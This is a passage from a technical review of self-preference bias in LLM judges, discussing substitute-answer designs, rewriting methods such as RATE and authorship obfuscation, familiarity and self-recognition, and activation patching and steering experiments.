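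They also tried two stricter ways of choosing substitutes. One kept only wrong answers that reached the same final result as the judge's, and the other used only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. Averaged over mathematics, code and MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B's surplus fell from 12.8 points to 7.9 under both. The remaining effect is substantial, but the drop suggests that over a third of the original surplus came from poorly matched substitutes. For four of the 11 judges, all with fairly small estimates, the surplus changed sign between methods.

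Matching is harder for open-ended tasks. On news summaries, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points more likely to choose a substitute's inferior summary than its own. This may reflect a bias against its own work, or the substitutes, which included Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, may have written better summaries of those articles than GPT-4 did. The label "inferior to the reference" doesn't measure how much worse a summary is.

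The opposite error occurs when the substitute resembles the judge. If a judge adds 15 points to its own wrong answers and 10 to those of a related model, using that model as the substitute gives a measured surplus of only 5 points. Roytburg and colleagues found that excluding models from the judge's family hardly changed their results. But models from different companies may also be related, for instance if one was trained on the other's outputs, and there is no complete record of such links.

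### Correctness is not the whole of quality

A unit test or an answer key measures only whether an answer is correct, which is a problem when the judge is asked about more than correctness. The instructions for code were roughly limited to correctness, but for mathematics and MMLU, Roytburg and colleagues asked the judge to "evaluate the quality" of the answers. A judge that prefers a clear explanation with a wrong final step to an unexplained correct answer has chosen badly, but it may not have favoured its own authorship. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a preference for persuasive writing could explain the large surpluses on MMLU.

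The restriction to failures also limits what the results apply to. Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point surplus in mathematics comes from 20 usable questions out of 500, all of which it and at least one other model answered wrongly. The surplus doesn't measure how the judge treats its own correct answers, and it would have little effect on the judge's overall score in mathematics.

Comparisons between judges are affected too, because each judge fails a different set of questions. The 3B model's failures include many problems that are easy for the 72B model. The surplus could therefore rise with model size partly because larger models fail harder questions, rather than because they show greater favouritism. Comparing judges only on questions that all of them failed would test this, but few questions would be left.

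## Rewriting an answer to change its style and keep its quality

When researchers replace a judge's wrong answer with another model's, both the author and the mistake change. Rewriting the answer instead is meant to change only its style.

The ideal rewrite would put the rival's answer in the judge's style and keep every fact, gap and error. A judge grading it blind would in effect be grading an answer of its own that is exactly as good as the rival's, so its verdict would be Y(own, Q(other)). Subtracting its verdict on the rival's original answer gives the natural direct effect at the rival's quality, which is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 in the original worked example. Rewriting the judge's answers in the rival's style would give the effect at the judge's quality, which is 0.66 − 0.58 = 0.08.

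This method would not require measuring quality. It would also not need the cross-world assumption, because each rewritten answer keeps the quality that its author reached on that question.

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, give a mathematical reason for using rewrites. In their simplest model, the scores from a panel of judges are x = uq + vc, where q is quality, c is a nuisance such as length, and u and v describe how strongly each judge responds to them. If q and c are independent with the same normal distribution, and u and v are perpendicular and of equal length, rotating u and v together leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so even unlimited scores can't show which direction is quality. If the judges also score a rewrite that changes only c, subtracting the two sets of scores cancels uq and reveals v. They used such differences to reweight panels of judges, and accuracy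 on Chatbot Arena rose to 64.6 percent, from 59.6 percent with the best earlier method they tested.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) describes ideal counterfactual texts, in which only the intended attribute changes, as intractable. It treats a language model's rewrites as approximations in which other attributes may change too.

### Why RATE rewrites twice

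Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, developed a way to use imperfect rewrites. They studied reward models, which give a response a numerical score for use in training, and asked how much that score depends on an attribute such as sentiment or length. Their method has four steps:

1. Label each response as having the attribute (W = 1) or lacking it (W = 0).
2. Have a language model reverse the attribute and change nothing else.
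3. Have it reverse the attribute again, which restores the original value.
4. Score the two rewritten versions, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.

The original response is the starting point for the rewrites, but the calculation doesn't use its score. One of their examples shows why. They took film reviews that began with a vowel, added typos to 30 percent of the words, and estimated how much the opening vowel affected the score. The true effect should be about zero. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to begin with a vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6.

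Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero, because neither has typos.

Let R be the score and Re(y, w) the result of rewriting response y so that its attribute has the value w. The estimate for one response is

- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if the response lacked the attribute
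- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the response had it

For authorship, let W = 1 mean that an answer is in the judge's style. Averaging the first line over the rival's answers estimates the natural direct effect at the rival's quality, and averaging the second over the judge's answers estimates it at the judge's own quality. RATE also reports an overall average, weighted by the number of answers of each kind. If the numbers were equal, this average would be 0.09 in the worked example.

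The method makes two assumptions. The first is that the side effects of rewriting follow the same distribution in both directions, so the rewriter is no more likely to fix typos when it adds the attribute than when it removes it. The second is additivity, meaning that the score is the sum of one part that depends on the attribute and on everything rewriting leaves unchanged, and another that depends on the side effects. The second part then has the same expected value for both rewritten versions, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it on average. Reber and colleagues describe these conditions as only sufficient, and offer the proof to show that imperfect rewrites can work.

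### What happens when the assumptions fail

Suppose a text by the rival scores 5.0, the judge's style adds 0.3 points, and the polish from rewriting adds 0.4, no matter how many times the text is rewritten. Rewriting the text in the judge's style raises its score to 5.0 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 5.7. A single rewrite is compared with the original, so it gives an estimate of 5.7 − 5.0 = 0.7 for the effect of style. Rewriting the text back removes the style but leaves the polish, for a score of 5.4. The double rewrite compares the two rewritten versions, which gives the correct estimate of 5.7 − 5.4 = 0.3.

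The table shows what happens if rewriting back works differently.

| Result of rewriting back | Score after one rewrite | Score after two | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style gone, 0.4 of polish | 5.7 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Style gone, only 0.1 of polish | 5.7 | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| Half the style left, 0.4 of polish | 5.7 | 5.55 | 0.15 |
| Style gone, polish doubled to 0.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 | −0.1 |

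The first assumption also rules out side effects that accumulate, as in the last row. If the second pass improves the text as much as the first did, the judge appears to dislike its own style.

Some evidence suggests that language models are better at adding an attribute than at removing one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated rewrites from 1 to 10, and direct rewrites averaged 9.38 for adding an attribute and 7.97 for removing one. A more guided procedure narrowed the gap to 9.60 against 9.32. If a low rating means that part of the attribute survived, the error in the third row of the table is the most likely one, and RATE would tend to understate the effect.

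### How RATE performed in tests

Reber and colleagues repeated the vowel experiment with different numbers of typos. As the typos increased, RATE's estimate stayed close to zero, while the single-rewrite estimate and the simple difference between the two groups of reviews became more negative.

In a second test, they estimated the effect of length on a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They raised the share of long reviews from 50 to 100 percent among positive reviews and lowered it to zero among negative ones. The simple difference changed greatly, while the single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate barely moved. A third test, on the effect of helpfulness in 5,148 responses, also gave stable estimates, but the true effect there is unknown, so the test can show only that the estimates are stable.

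For real reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than the simple difference did. One response about the history of video games, written in lower case, shows how this can happen. The original scored 0.117, a longer version by GPT-4o scored 0.155, and a version that GPT-4o then shortened scored 0.147. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 with the single rewrite and 0.007 with the double rewrite, probably because most of the gain came from tidying the text. But if the last version was still longer than the original, the double rewrite understates the effect of length.

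### Why authorship is harder to rewrite than sentiment

"Write this as the judge would have" is a harder instruction for a rewriter to follow than "make this review positive", because positive sentiment is a familiar idea and many of the judge's habits have never been described. The instruction may also have no clear meaning for a given text. When Reber and colleagues had a neutral question about folding clothes rewritten to have positive sentiment and then rewritten back, the result was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". A one-line answer may also have no style to change, so a rewriter would have to invent one.

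The rewriter leaves traces of its own style in the text. If the judge does the rewriting, some of its style gets into the version meant to sound like the rival, and the estimate is too low, as in the third row of the table. An unrelated rewriter leaves its traces in both versions, where they should cancel out, but it may imitate the judge badly. If its imitation contains only the features worth 0.1 to the judge, the estimate will be 0.1 instead of 0.3.

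Nor does rewriting erase the original author. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1 percent of the time, and accuracy stayed above 90 percent when another model had rephrased or translated the texts. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, used a simpler classifier on eight models from different families, where guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time:

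| Version of the text | Author identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% |
| About a third of the sentences paraphrased | 77.9% |
| Fully paraphrased | 71.9% |
| Fully paraphrased, with opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation removed | 55.9% |

Some of the evidence of authorship that survives rewriting is content. Sun, Yin and colleagues describe ChatGPT as inclined to detailed explanations and Claude as more concise, so making a concise answer sound like ChatGPT may require adding explanations, which most grading criteria would count as quality. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) argues that whether paraphrasing changes a text's authorship depends on the purpose. Where ideas matter, the author is still the person who had them, but for detecting AI text, authorship depends on whose patterns of wording the text matches. An LLM judge could respond to either the ideas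 or the wording.

A judge may also value style differently in good and bad answers. RATE still works in that case if rewriting doesn't change quality, but not if the rewriter corrects mistakes. In the worked example, suppose that rewriting the rival's answers in either style raises the share of good ones from 50 to 60 percent. The judge would then approve 63 percent of them in its own style and 54 percent in the rival's. The double rewrite gives 0.63 − 0.54 = 0.09 instead of the true 0.10, because rewriting makes more of the answers good and the judge favours its own style less in good answers. A single rewrite, compared with the original answers, gives 0.63 − 0.50 = 0.13.

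Chen, Wang and colleagues avoided imitation by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same new style. The DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points with an "attractive" style, and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 8.4 to 5.9 with a "humorous" one. The researchers suggest that content may account for the remaining scores.

This is reasonable evidence that style matters, but the size of the drop in the DBG score is hard to interpret because the score also depends on the quality gap. If DeepSeek-V3 improved the weaker model's answers more, the score would have fallen even if the judge's bias had stayed the same. The remaining score could also come from poor judgment rather than a preference for particular content.

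### Two synonyms and a full paraphrase

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, compared a very small edit with a much larger one. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Five models each chose an option and gave a short reason. The same models then judged pairs of answers with exactly one correct option. The models saw each pair in both orders, and Mahbub and Feng discarded verdicts that changed with the order. The most interesting cases were those where the judge's own answer was wrong.

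For the small edit, Llama-3.3-70B replaced two words in the judge's reason with synonyms. All five judges then chose their own wrong answers less often. Mahbub and Feng repeated the test with four more judges:

| Judge | Chose the rival's correct answer, before → after | Recognised its own answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
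| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

They conclude that the edit works by making the judge's own text harder to recognise. Their main evidence is that the same edits changed a judge's preferences much more when the edited answer was its own than when it was another model's. This is a good comparison because a general loss of quality should affect both. In a separate check, 30 people made 2,500 comparisons of original and edited answers, and a statistical test showed no difference in quality.

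The table fits the recognition explanation less well. Mistral-Small-24B hardly ever recognised its own answers even before the edit, yet its verdicts improved the most. Discarding inconsistent verdicts might also account for part of the gain. Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer in 70 cases and the rival's correct one in 30. If the edit makes ten of the 70 verdicts depend on the order of the answers, and the researchers discard those ten, accuracy rises from 30 percent to 33 percent (30 of 90), even though the judge still picks only 30 correct answers.

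The edit can also make a judge less likely to choose its own correct answers. Across all pairs with one correct option, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

For the larger edit, each judge paraphrased the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. The judges then chose their own wrong answers more often, although the edit should have helped the rival if judges favour their own style. They also became better at recognising which answer had originally been theirs. Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that the judge chooses the answer it agrees with once style no longer distinguishes the two.

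Agreement alone explains why a preference would survive the paraphrase, but it doesn't obviously explain why the preference would grow. Some judges may have liked the rival's style, and the paraphrase removed that advantage. A judge may also weaken an argument it considers wrong when paraphrasing it. The human check covered only the synonym edits, so it can't rule this out.

A judge that chooses an answer it agrees with isn't necessarily favouring itself, either. Roytburg and colleagues reran this set-up with other models' wrong answers in place of the judge's own. Qwen2.5-7B chose its own wrong answers 30.0 percent of the time, 6.5 points less often than the substitutes. Llama-3.1-8B chose its own 7.6 points less often. Only Llama 4 Scout chose its own more often, by 6.5 points out of 35.3. The first two judges had no excess preference for their own answers to remove, so a better verdict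 after an edit doesn't show that the edit removed bias.

Mahbub and Feng also swapped the reasons between the two answers. The three stronger judges were more likely to choose the rival's correct option when it came with a reason they had written themselves. This suggests that they respond to something in their own writing even when they disagree with the conclusion. They may be responding to style, or a strong model may write a better argument for the correct option than the rival did.

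Correctness is easier to preserve in programming. Mahbub and Feng had Qwen3-Coder-480B restyle programs by two Llama models, and discarded the 2 percent whose output changed on the test cases. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its own wrong programs with correct ones by GPT-3.5 Turbo, restyling its programs raised its accuracy from 22.7 to 54.5 percent. But these figures appear to be only 5 and 12 correct verdicts out of 22, and the model's recognition of its own programs didn't fall (13.6 percent before, 14.3 after). When the correct programs were by Phi-3.5 Mini, accuracy stayed at 13.3 percent.

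### Preserving the text or removing the author

Changing two words in an answer preserves nearly all of its content but leaves most of the stylistic traces of its author. A full paraphrase removes more of those traces but can change more of the content.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, analyse a similar trade-off for studies that compare existing texts instead of rewriting them. They divide a text into the attribute of interest and everything else. The natural effect of an attribute (a different sense of "natural" from the one in mediation analysis) includes the effects of whatever usually comes with it. The isolated effect is the attribute's effect when the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without it. For a judge, the attribute could be the author's style, and the rest would include the answer's content and quality.

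Since no one can hold every other detail of a text constant, researchers have to summarise the rest, for instance as a list of word categories or a string of numbers from a language model. Lin and colleagues assess the summary in two ways:

- **Fidelity** is how well the attribute and the summary together predict the outcome. They measure it by the average squared prediction error, σ².
- **Overlap** is whether texts with the same summary occur both with and without the attribute. They measure it by the average squared weight, ν², that the analysis has to give the texts to make the two groups comparable.

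Lower values are better for both. The bias from what the summary leaves out is at most σ × ν × C, where C depends on how much the missing information would explain.

A detailed summary improves fidelity but can ruin overlap, because it may reveal who wrote the text. Suppose the judge wrote half of the texts with a given summary. Each text then gets a weight of 2, and ν² is 4. If the summary instead makes it 97 percent likely that the judge wrote the text, the few texts by the rival with that summary get a weight of 1/0.03, or about 33, and ν² rises to about 34. The limit on the bias is then almost three times as wide, unless the extra detail cuts σ to about a third. This problem is realistic because classifiers can identify authors with 97 percent accuracy.

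In a test on product reviews with known effects, Lin and colleagues summarised the rest of each text with two to nine word categories. Adding categories brought the estimates closer to the truth, because fidelity improved more than overlap worsened. In another test, on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, one detailed summary had very poor overlap, and compressing it to 200 numbers brought the estimate closer to a clinical trial's result. But all the confidence intervals in the Reddit test included zero, so it can't show which summary is best.

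Rewriting creates the overlap that existing texts lack, since it can produce the rival's content in something like the judge's style. The cost is that the rewriter may alter the content while doing so. (Editing the judge's activations instead of the text avoids that cost, but has problems of its own.)

### Checks on the rewrites

Researchers who rely on rewrites should measure quality before and after rewriting, because even small changes in quality affect the estimate. In the worked example, the judge approves its own good answers 30 percentage points more often than its own bad ones, so a rewrite that raises the share of good answers by 5 percentage points adds 0.015 to a single-rewrite estimate. Unit tests can detect changes in a program's correctness, but people should help check the quality of prose.

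Language models are unreliable at checking whether a rewrite has changed anything important. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators determined which edits changed only the wording and which changed how far the claim went. With strictness set so that the judges kept their verdict on 94.5 percent of the wording-only edits, they changed it on only 31.9 percent of the others. They were particularly poor at detecting when a claim had become more confident, for example through the loss of a hedge. A change of style can easily remove hedges, so a judge's verdict that nothing important has changed is weak evidence that the rewrite kept the answer's quality.

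Chen, Chen and colleagues also used a different model family for each of the three tasks of making, verifying and judging the edits. Shin and Sala used one of their judges, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the rewriter. That may do little harm when the aim is to vary formatting, but it would be a poor choice for measuring authorship bias. Repeating the analysis with several unrelated rewriters is safer. If the estimate changes greatly from one rewriter to another, it probably reflects the rewriters' habits.

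Another check is to run an author classifier on the texts before and after rewriting. If it still attributes the rival's answers to the rival after a rewrite meant to give them the judge's style, the rewrite changed little. Accuracy needn't fall to chance, because the classifier may be using content that the rewrite should keep. It may also rely on features that don't affect the judge's verdicts.

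The last check is a placebo, in which the rewriter rewrites the rival's answer but keeps the rival's style. In the example, this raises the score from 5.0 to 5.4, so polish alone adds 0.4. The version in the judge's style scores 5.7, which gives an estimate of 5.7 − 5.4 = 0.3 for the effect of style. The placebo never had the judge's style, so no traces of it can remain, and the estimate is still 0.3 when the double rewrite gives 0.15. But a rewriter told to keep the style may hardly change the text. If it adds only 0.1 of polish, the placebo scores 5.1 and the estimate rises to 0.6. Running both the placebo and the double rewrite is useful because a difference between their estimates shows that at least one of them is wrong.

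## What carries the part that quality does not explain: familiarity, recognition and internal components

Good rewrites can show how much a judge favours its own answers at equal quality, but not why. The judge might favour text that it can easily predict, or it might recognise its own work. It might also reward a habit, such as writing long answers, that it shares with many other models. Each possibility adds a mediator between authorship and the verdict, on a path that bypasses quality.

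Dividing the direct effect between these mediators is harder than separating it from quality. If good answers are easier to predict than bad ones, quality affects both predictability and the verdict, so a study of predictability has to adjust for quality, which authorship also affects. Two mediators can also lie on the same path. If a judge recognises its own work because the text is easy to predict, the same part of the effect runs through both predictability and recognition, and the shares that separate studies assign to them can add up to more than 100 percent.

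### Familiarity

Perplexity measures how unfamiliar a text is to a language model. The model reads the text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. More predictable text has a lower perplexity, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it.

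Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this familiarity explains self-preference. They grouped pairs of Chatbot Arena answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer. Four of the six open models they tested favoured the more familiar answer more strongly than the voters did. In these four, this preference was about as strong whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own. In mediation terms, authorship made little difference once familiarity was fixed.

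GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference in the study, is missing from this analysis because the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexities. They added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models as judges, and these also favoured familiar text more than people did. But the data contained no human votes on answers by those models, so this result doesn't show how they judge their own answers.

One of the four judges, oasst-pythia-12b, also fits the familiarity theory badly. Its own answers were more predictable to it, and it favoured predictable text more than people did, yet it slightly underrated its own answers compared with human votes. Either familiarity isn't enough to produce self-preference, or something else cancelled its effect.

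Even where the pattern holds, it may reflect the judge's competence rather than a preference for familiar text. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that a text may be unfamiliar because the judge doesn't fully understand its subject. Competence would then affect both the perplexity and the verdict.

### What the 61 percent measures

Awuni and colleagues tested familiarity in their crossed design. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for all other answers, or perplexities of about 2 and 4.

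They then added the difference in log-probability between the two answers to a logistic regression that already included their other controls. The coefficient for a shared family fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61 percent. In an otherwise even contest, this reduces the same-family answer's estimated chance of winning from 57 percent to 53 percent. The coefficient was still statistically significant (p = 0.006).

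Awuni and colleagues call the 61 percent drop descriptive and reject the conclusion that familiarity mediates 61 percent of family preference. One of their reasons is that coefficients from different logistic regressions aren't directly comparable, because adding a variable can change the other coefficients even when it mediates nothing.

For example, suppose half of all answers have an 88 percent chance of winning and the other half have a 12 percent chance. A shared family adds 1 to the log-odds in both groups and is unrelated to which group an answer is in. It raises the two chances to 95 and 27 percent, so the average rises from 50 to 61 percent. A regression that omits the groups gives a coefficient of 0.45 for a shared family, and one that includes them gives 1.0.

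In this example, adding the variable makes the family coefficient larger, which would hide mediation rather than exaggerate it. The distortion is probably tiny in the actual data, because the coefficient for log-probability was only 0.144 per standard deviation. That would change the family coefficient by less than 1 percent.

A more serious problem is that likely text may also be better. The regression estimates the 0.144 slope partly by comparing different answers, without a measure of each answer's individual quality. If half of that slope came from quality, familiarity would account for only about 31 percent of the family coefficient. Every judge read every pair, so a regression that compared the judges' verdicts on the same pair could remove the effect of any quality that all judges value equally.

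That would still leave preferences particular to one family. Suppose a family's models write bulleted answers and reward bullets, and that their training also makes bulleted text predictable to them. Log-probability would then act as a marker for bullets. Adding it to the regression would shrink the family coefficient, even if predictability itself had no effect on the verdict. (A broad measure of similarity in style and meaning did not predict the verdicts, but it doesn't isolate features such as lists.)

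The estimate also has an error in the other direction, because the researchers calculated log-probability from only the first 400 characters of each answer, and a noisy measure of a mediator usually captures too little of its effect. The true share could therefore be above or below 61 percent. The researchers note that a stronger experiment would vary predictability while keeping quality fixed.

No judge in this study saw its own answers, so the family preference cannot come from judges correctly recognising their own work. A judge could still have mistaken text from another model in its family for its own.

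### Length, familiarity and recognition compared

Pombal and colleagues checked several explanations on the same data. They recalculated their leniency ratio for groups of outputs that were similar in length or perplexity. A ratio of 1 means that a judge treats its own failures like those of other families. They also asked each judge whether it had written each output, then grouped the judge's own outputs by its answer.

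| Benchmark | Shortest quarter | Longest quarter | Most familiar quarter | Recognised as own | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programs) | 0.90 | 5.32 | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench (medical chats) | 0.96 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval (simple instructions) | 1.07 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

The length columns cover all twelve judges. The other columns cover only the nine open-weight judges, so they leave out GPT-5, which has by far the largest ratio on programs.

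If familiarity explained everything, judges should be equally lenient with their own and other models' outputs when these are equally familiar. For programs, the ratio in the most familiar quarter is 1.48, with a confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.61, which is evidence against familiarity as the whole explanation. The other two benchmarks provide little evidence, since their ratios are close to 1. The comparison is also inexact, because a quarter of all outputs is a broad group and a judge's own programs may be the most familiar ones within it. The less familiar quarters contain too few of the judges' own outputs for a useful comparison.

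Length matters for programs, although the ratio doesn't rise steadily (the middle quarters are at 3.12 and 2.66). Pombal and colleagues suggest that long outputs are harder to evaluate. If so, the pattern reflects the judges' competence at least as much as a preference for length.

Compared with how they treated programs from other families, judges were more lenient with programs they recognised as their own and stricter with their own programs that they did not recognise. On IFEval, though, the intervals for recognised and unrecognised outputs overlap.

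This is still a correlation, and recognition may not be what causes the leniency. A judge might claim to have written any program that looks correct to it. The incorrect programs it claims would then be the ones it wrongly passes, even if authorship never influenced a verdict. Differences between judges could also contribute, if those that claim most of their own work happen to be more biased. It would help to check other models' programs that the judge wrongly claims. If the judge is just as lenient with those, then either its belief about authorship or how correct the program looks matters more than who actually wrote it.

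### Training a judge to recognise itself

To test whether recognition causes preference, a researcher has to change how well a model recognizes its own text and measure whether its preference for that text changes too. Panickssery and colleagues did this in 2024 with news summaries. They use "self-recognition" to mean only the ability to tell one's own text from others', and do not claim that the model has a concept of itself. Without special training, GPT-4 could tell its own text from others' 73.5 percent of the time.

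The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on examples that showed two summaries of the same article and asked which one the model had written. With examples from 500 articles, both models became more than 90 percent accurate. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models which summaries of 500 other articles were better. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition, and this also held when the training and test articles came from different news collections.

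The summaries compared were the same before and after fine-tuning, so better writing can't explain the rise. But fine-tuning may have changed other things besides recognition.

It changed the judges' confidence. The study's scores for recognition and preference are average probabilities, so they depend on a judge's confidence as well as its choices. Suppose a judge prefers its own summary in 60 of 100 pairs and always gives its choice a probability of 0.6. Its self-preference score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If its confidence rises to 0.95 and its choices stay the same, the score becomes 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. The recognition score would rise in the same way, and the two scores would appear to move together.

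The training may also have taught the model a habit of picking its own summary. Both questions show two summaries and ask for the answer "1" or "2", so the model may keep picking its own when asked which one is better. Preference would then rise because the training carried over to a similar-looking question, rather than because the judge prefers a text it recognises.

Panickssery and colleagues tried to rule out side effects by fine-tuning the models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary that was longer, had more vowels or was more readable. They also trained models to always answer "1" or to answer at random. All these models fell on the same line as the ones trained on recognition, and the researchers take this as support for their account.

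However, habits carried over from one task to the other would produce the same result. A model that has learned to pick the longer summary whatever the question will get the same score for recognition and preference. A model that always answers "1" will score 0.5 on both when each pair is shown in both orders. Both models would lie on a rising line of preference against recognition even if recognition had no influence on preference.

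The results for individual pairs of summaries are mixed as well. The researchers measured the correlation between a judge's confidence that it had written a summary and its confidence that the summary was better. On one news collection, this correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 after the full training, but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2. Some fine-tuned models could no longer write proper summaries and produced only the characters "1" and "2", which is further evidence that the training affected more than one ability.

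Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments support the causal hypothesis without fully validating it, and that they did not control for quality. They suggested paraphrasing the text to prevent recognition, as Mahbub and Feng later did. The fine-tuning results do show that training a judge on a task that doesn't involve assessing quality can change its preference for its own text. I find that more convincing than the claim that recognition mediated the change.

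### Changing activations instead of text

Editing a text risks changing its quality, and fine-tuning changes the whole judge. A third option is to leave the text and the judge's weights unchanged and intervene on the judge's activations while it is running. Activations are the numbers a language model computes as it processes text through a series of layers.

In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run of the model into another. To study the effect of a name, for instance, the steps would be:

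1. Show the judge an answer labelled as its own, and store the activations of one component.
2. Show it the same answer labelled as a rival's, and record the verdict.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace that component's activations with the stored ones.
4. Subtract the verdict in step 2 from the verdict in step 3.

The difference is the indirect effect of the label through that component. The method comes from the work of Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues on gender bias, described earlier. It needs no cross-world assumption because it directly produces the mixed condition, in which the prompt contains one label and the component has the value it would have under the other.

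Patching works best when the two prompts differ by a word or two. Answers by two different authors have different lengths, and their tokens don't correspond. A researcher can still patch the last position in the prompt, where the judge is about to give its verdict, but in the later layers this may copy the finished verdict.

Steering is a simpler intervention. The researcher finds a direction in the activations, v, and adds some multiple of it while the judge is running:

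new activations = old activations + α × v

A common way to find v is to average the activations over examples of the desired behaviour and subtract the average over examples of the undesired behaviour.

### The judge that learned to pick the rival

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used steering to reduce self-preference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The judge compared its own news summaries with those by GPT-3.5, and a majority vote of three other models served as the reference. The researchers steered the judge with either a difference-of-averages vector or a vector optimised to change its choices. They derived each kind twice, from prompts that named the summaries' authors and from prompts that didn't. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the judge on examples of good and bad verdicts.

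The table shows how many verdicts each method reversed. Only the reversals in the first column of figures are improvements.

| Method | Wrongly chose its own summary | Rightly chose its own summary | Rightly chose the rival's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Averages, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised, authors named | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimised, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
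| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The paper's best-known figure is the 97 percent, but a judge that ignored the summaries and always picked the rival's would have reversal rates of 100, 100 and 0 percent. Both vectors based on averages produce rates close to these, so they seem to have pushed the judge towards the rival's summary whether or not its original choice was biased.

The steered judge could easily be worse than the original. Suppose the original gets 70 of 100 verdicts right, choosing its own summary in 40 and the rival's in 30, and wrongly chooses its own in the other 30. With authors hidden, steering with averages would reduce the correct verdicts to about 57, and steering with the optimised vector would reduce them to about 65. Fine-tuning would raise them to about 78, although it reverses only half of the biased choices.

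Barzdukas and colleagues report this instability and suggest that self-preference may involve several directions or may not be linear. The vectors may instead have captured a choice between two options and had little to do with self-preference in particular. According to the table, a simple warning in the prompt about bias reversed none of the biased choices but all of the judge's correct choices of its own summary. That would be very strange, so those figures may be the share of verdicts preserved instead of reversed.

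### Moving a score is not the same as explaining it

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied steering to seven influences on scores, including the stated author. To vary the stated author, they put a label such as "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of an otherwise identical answer.

In three open-weight judges, researchers found directions that separated the activations for biased prompts from those for neutral ones. Adding the direction for an influence to a neutral prompt's activations reproduced the biased scores, and subtracting it from a biased prompt's activations brought the scores back towards normal. Random directions of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect. The researchers kept the changes small enough that at least 93 percent of outputs remained valid and the ranking of answers was largely preserved. This limit matters because a large enough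 change can put a network into a state that no real prompt would produce.

These experiments show that the directions can change scores, but not that a label normally changes scores through them. A label might lower a score through one set of components while the researcher lowers it through another. Xu and colleagues claim only that their directions are sufficient to control the scores, and leave the question of the judge's natural pathway to a mediation test such as patching.

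They also found the directions using only cases in which the label or other cue had moved the score by at least two points out of ten, though they tested the steering on other inputs. The directions therefore reflect judges at their most biased.

### Eighty-two percent of which effect?

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) carried out a mediation analysis inside judges by intervening on 41 open-weight models. They found that 82 percent of "the biased effect" was indirect. This report has so far used "indirect" for the path through quality, but the term has a different meaning here, so the figure is not evidence that most of a judge's self-preference is deserved.

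The word has a different meaning here. A component in the middle of a network can influence the verdict directly, by adding to the activations that the output stage uses, or indirectly, by changing what later components compute. The 82 percent is the indirect share of this influence. This explains why a popular shortcut, which measures only each component's direct contribution to the output, ranked components very differently from experiments that disabled them (a correlation of 0.31).

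The researchers traced the judges' preferences for an answer's position in the prompt and for its length, which are also not biases about authorship. Disabling a small set of attention heads, components that move information between tokens, reduced position bias by 33 to 54 percent, compared with about 3 percent for random heads. Removing a single direction associated with length changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection.

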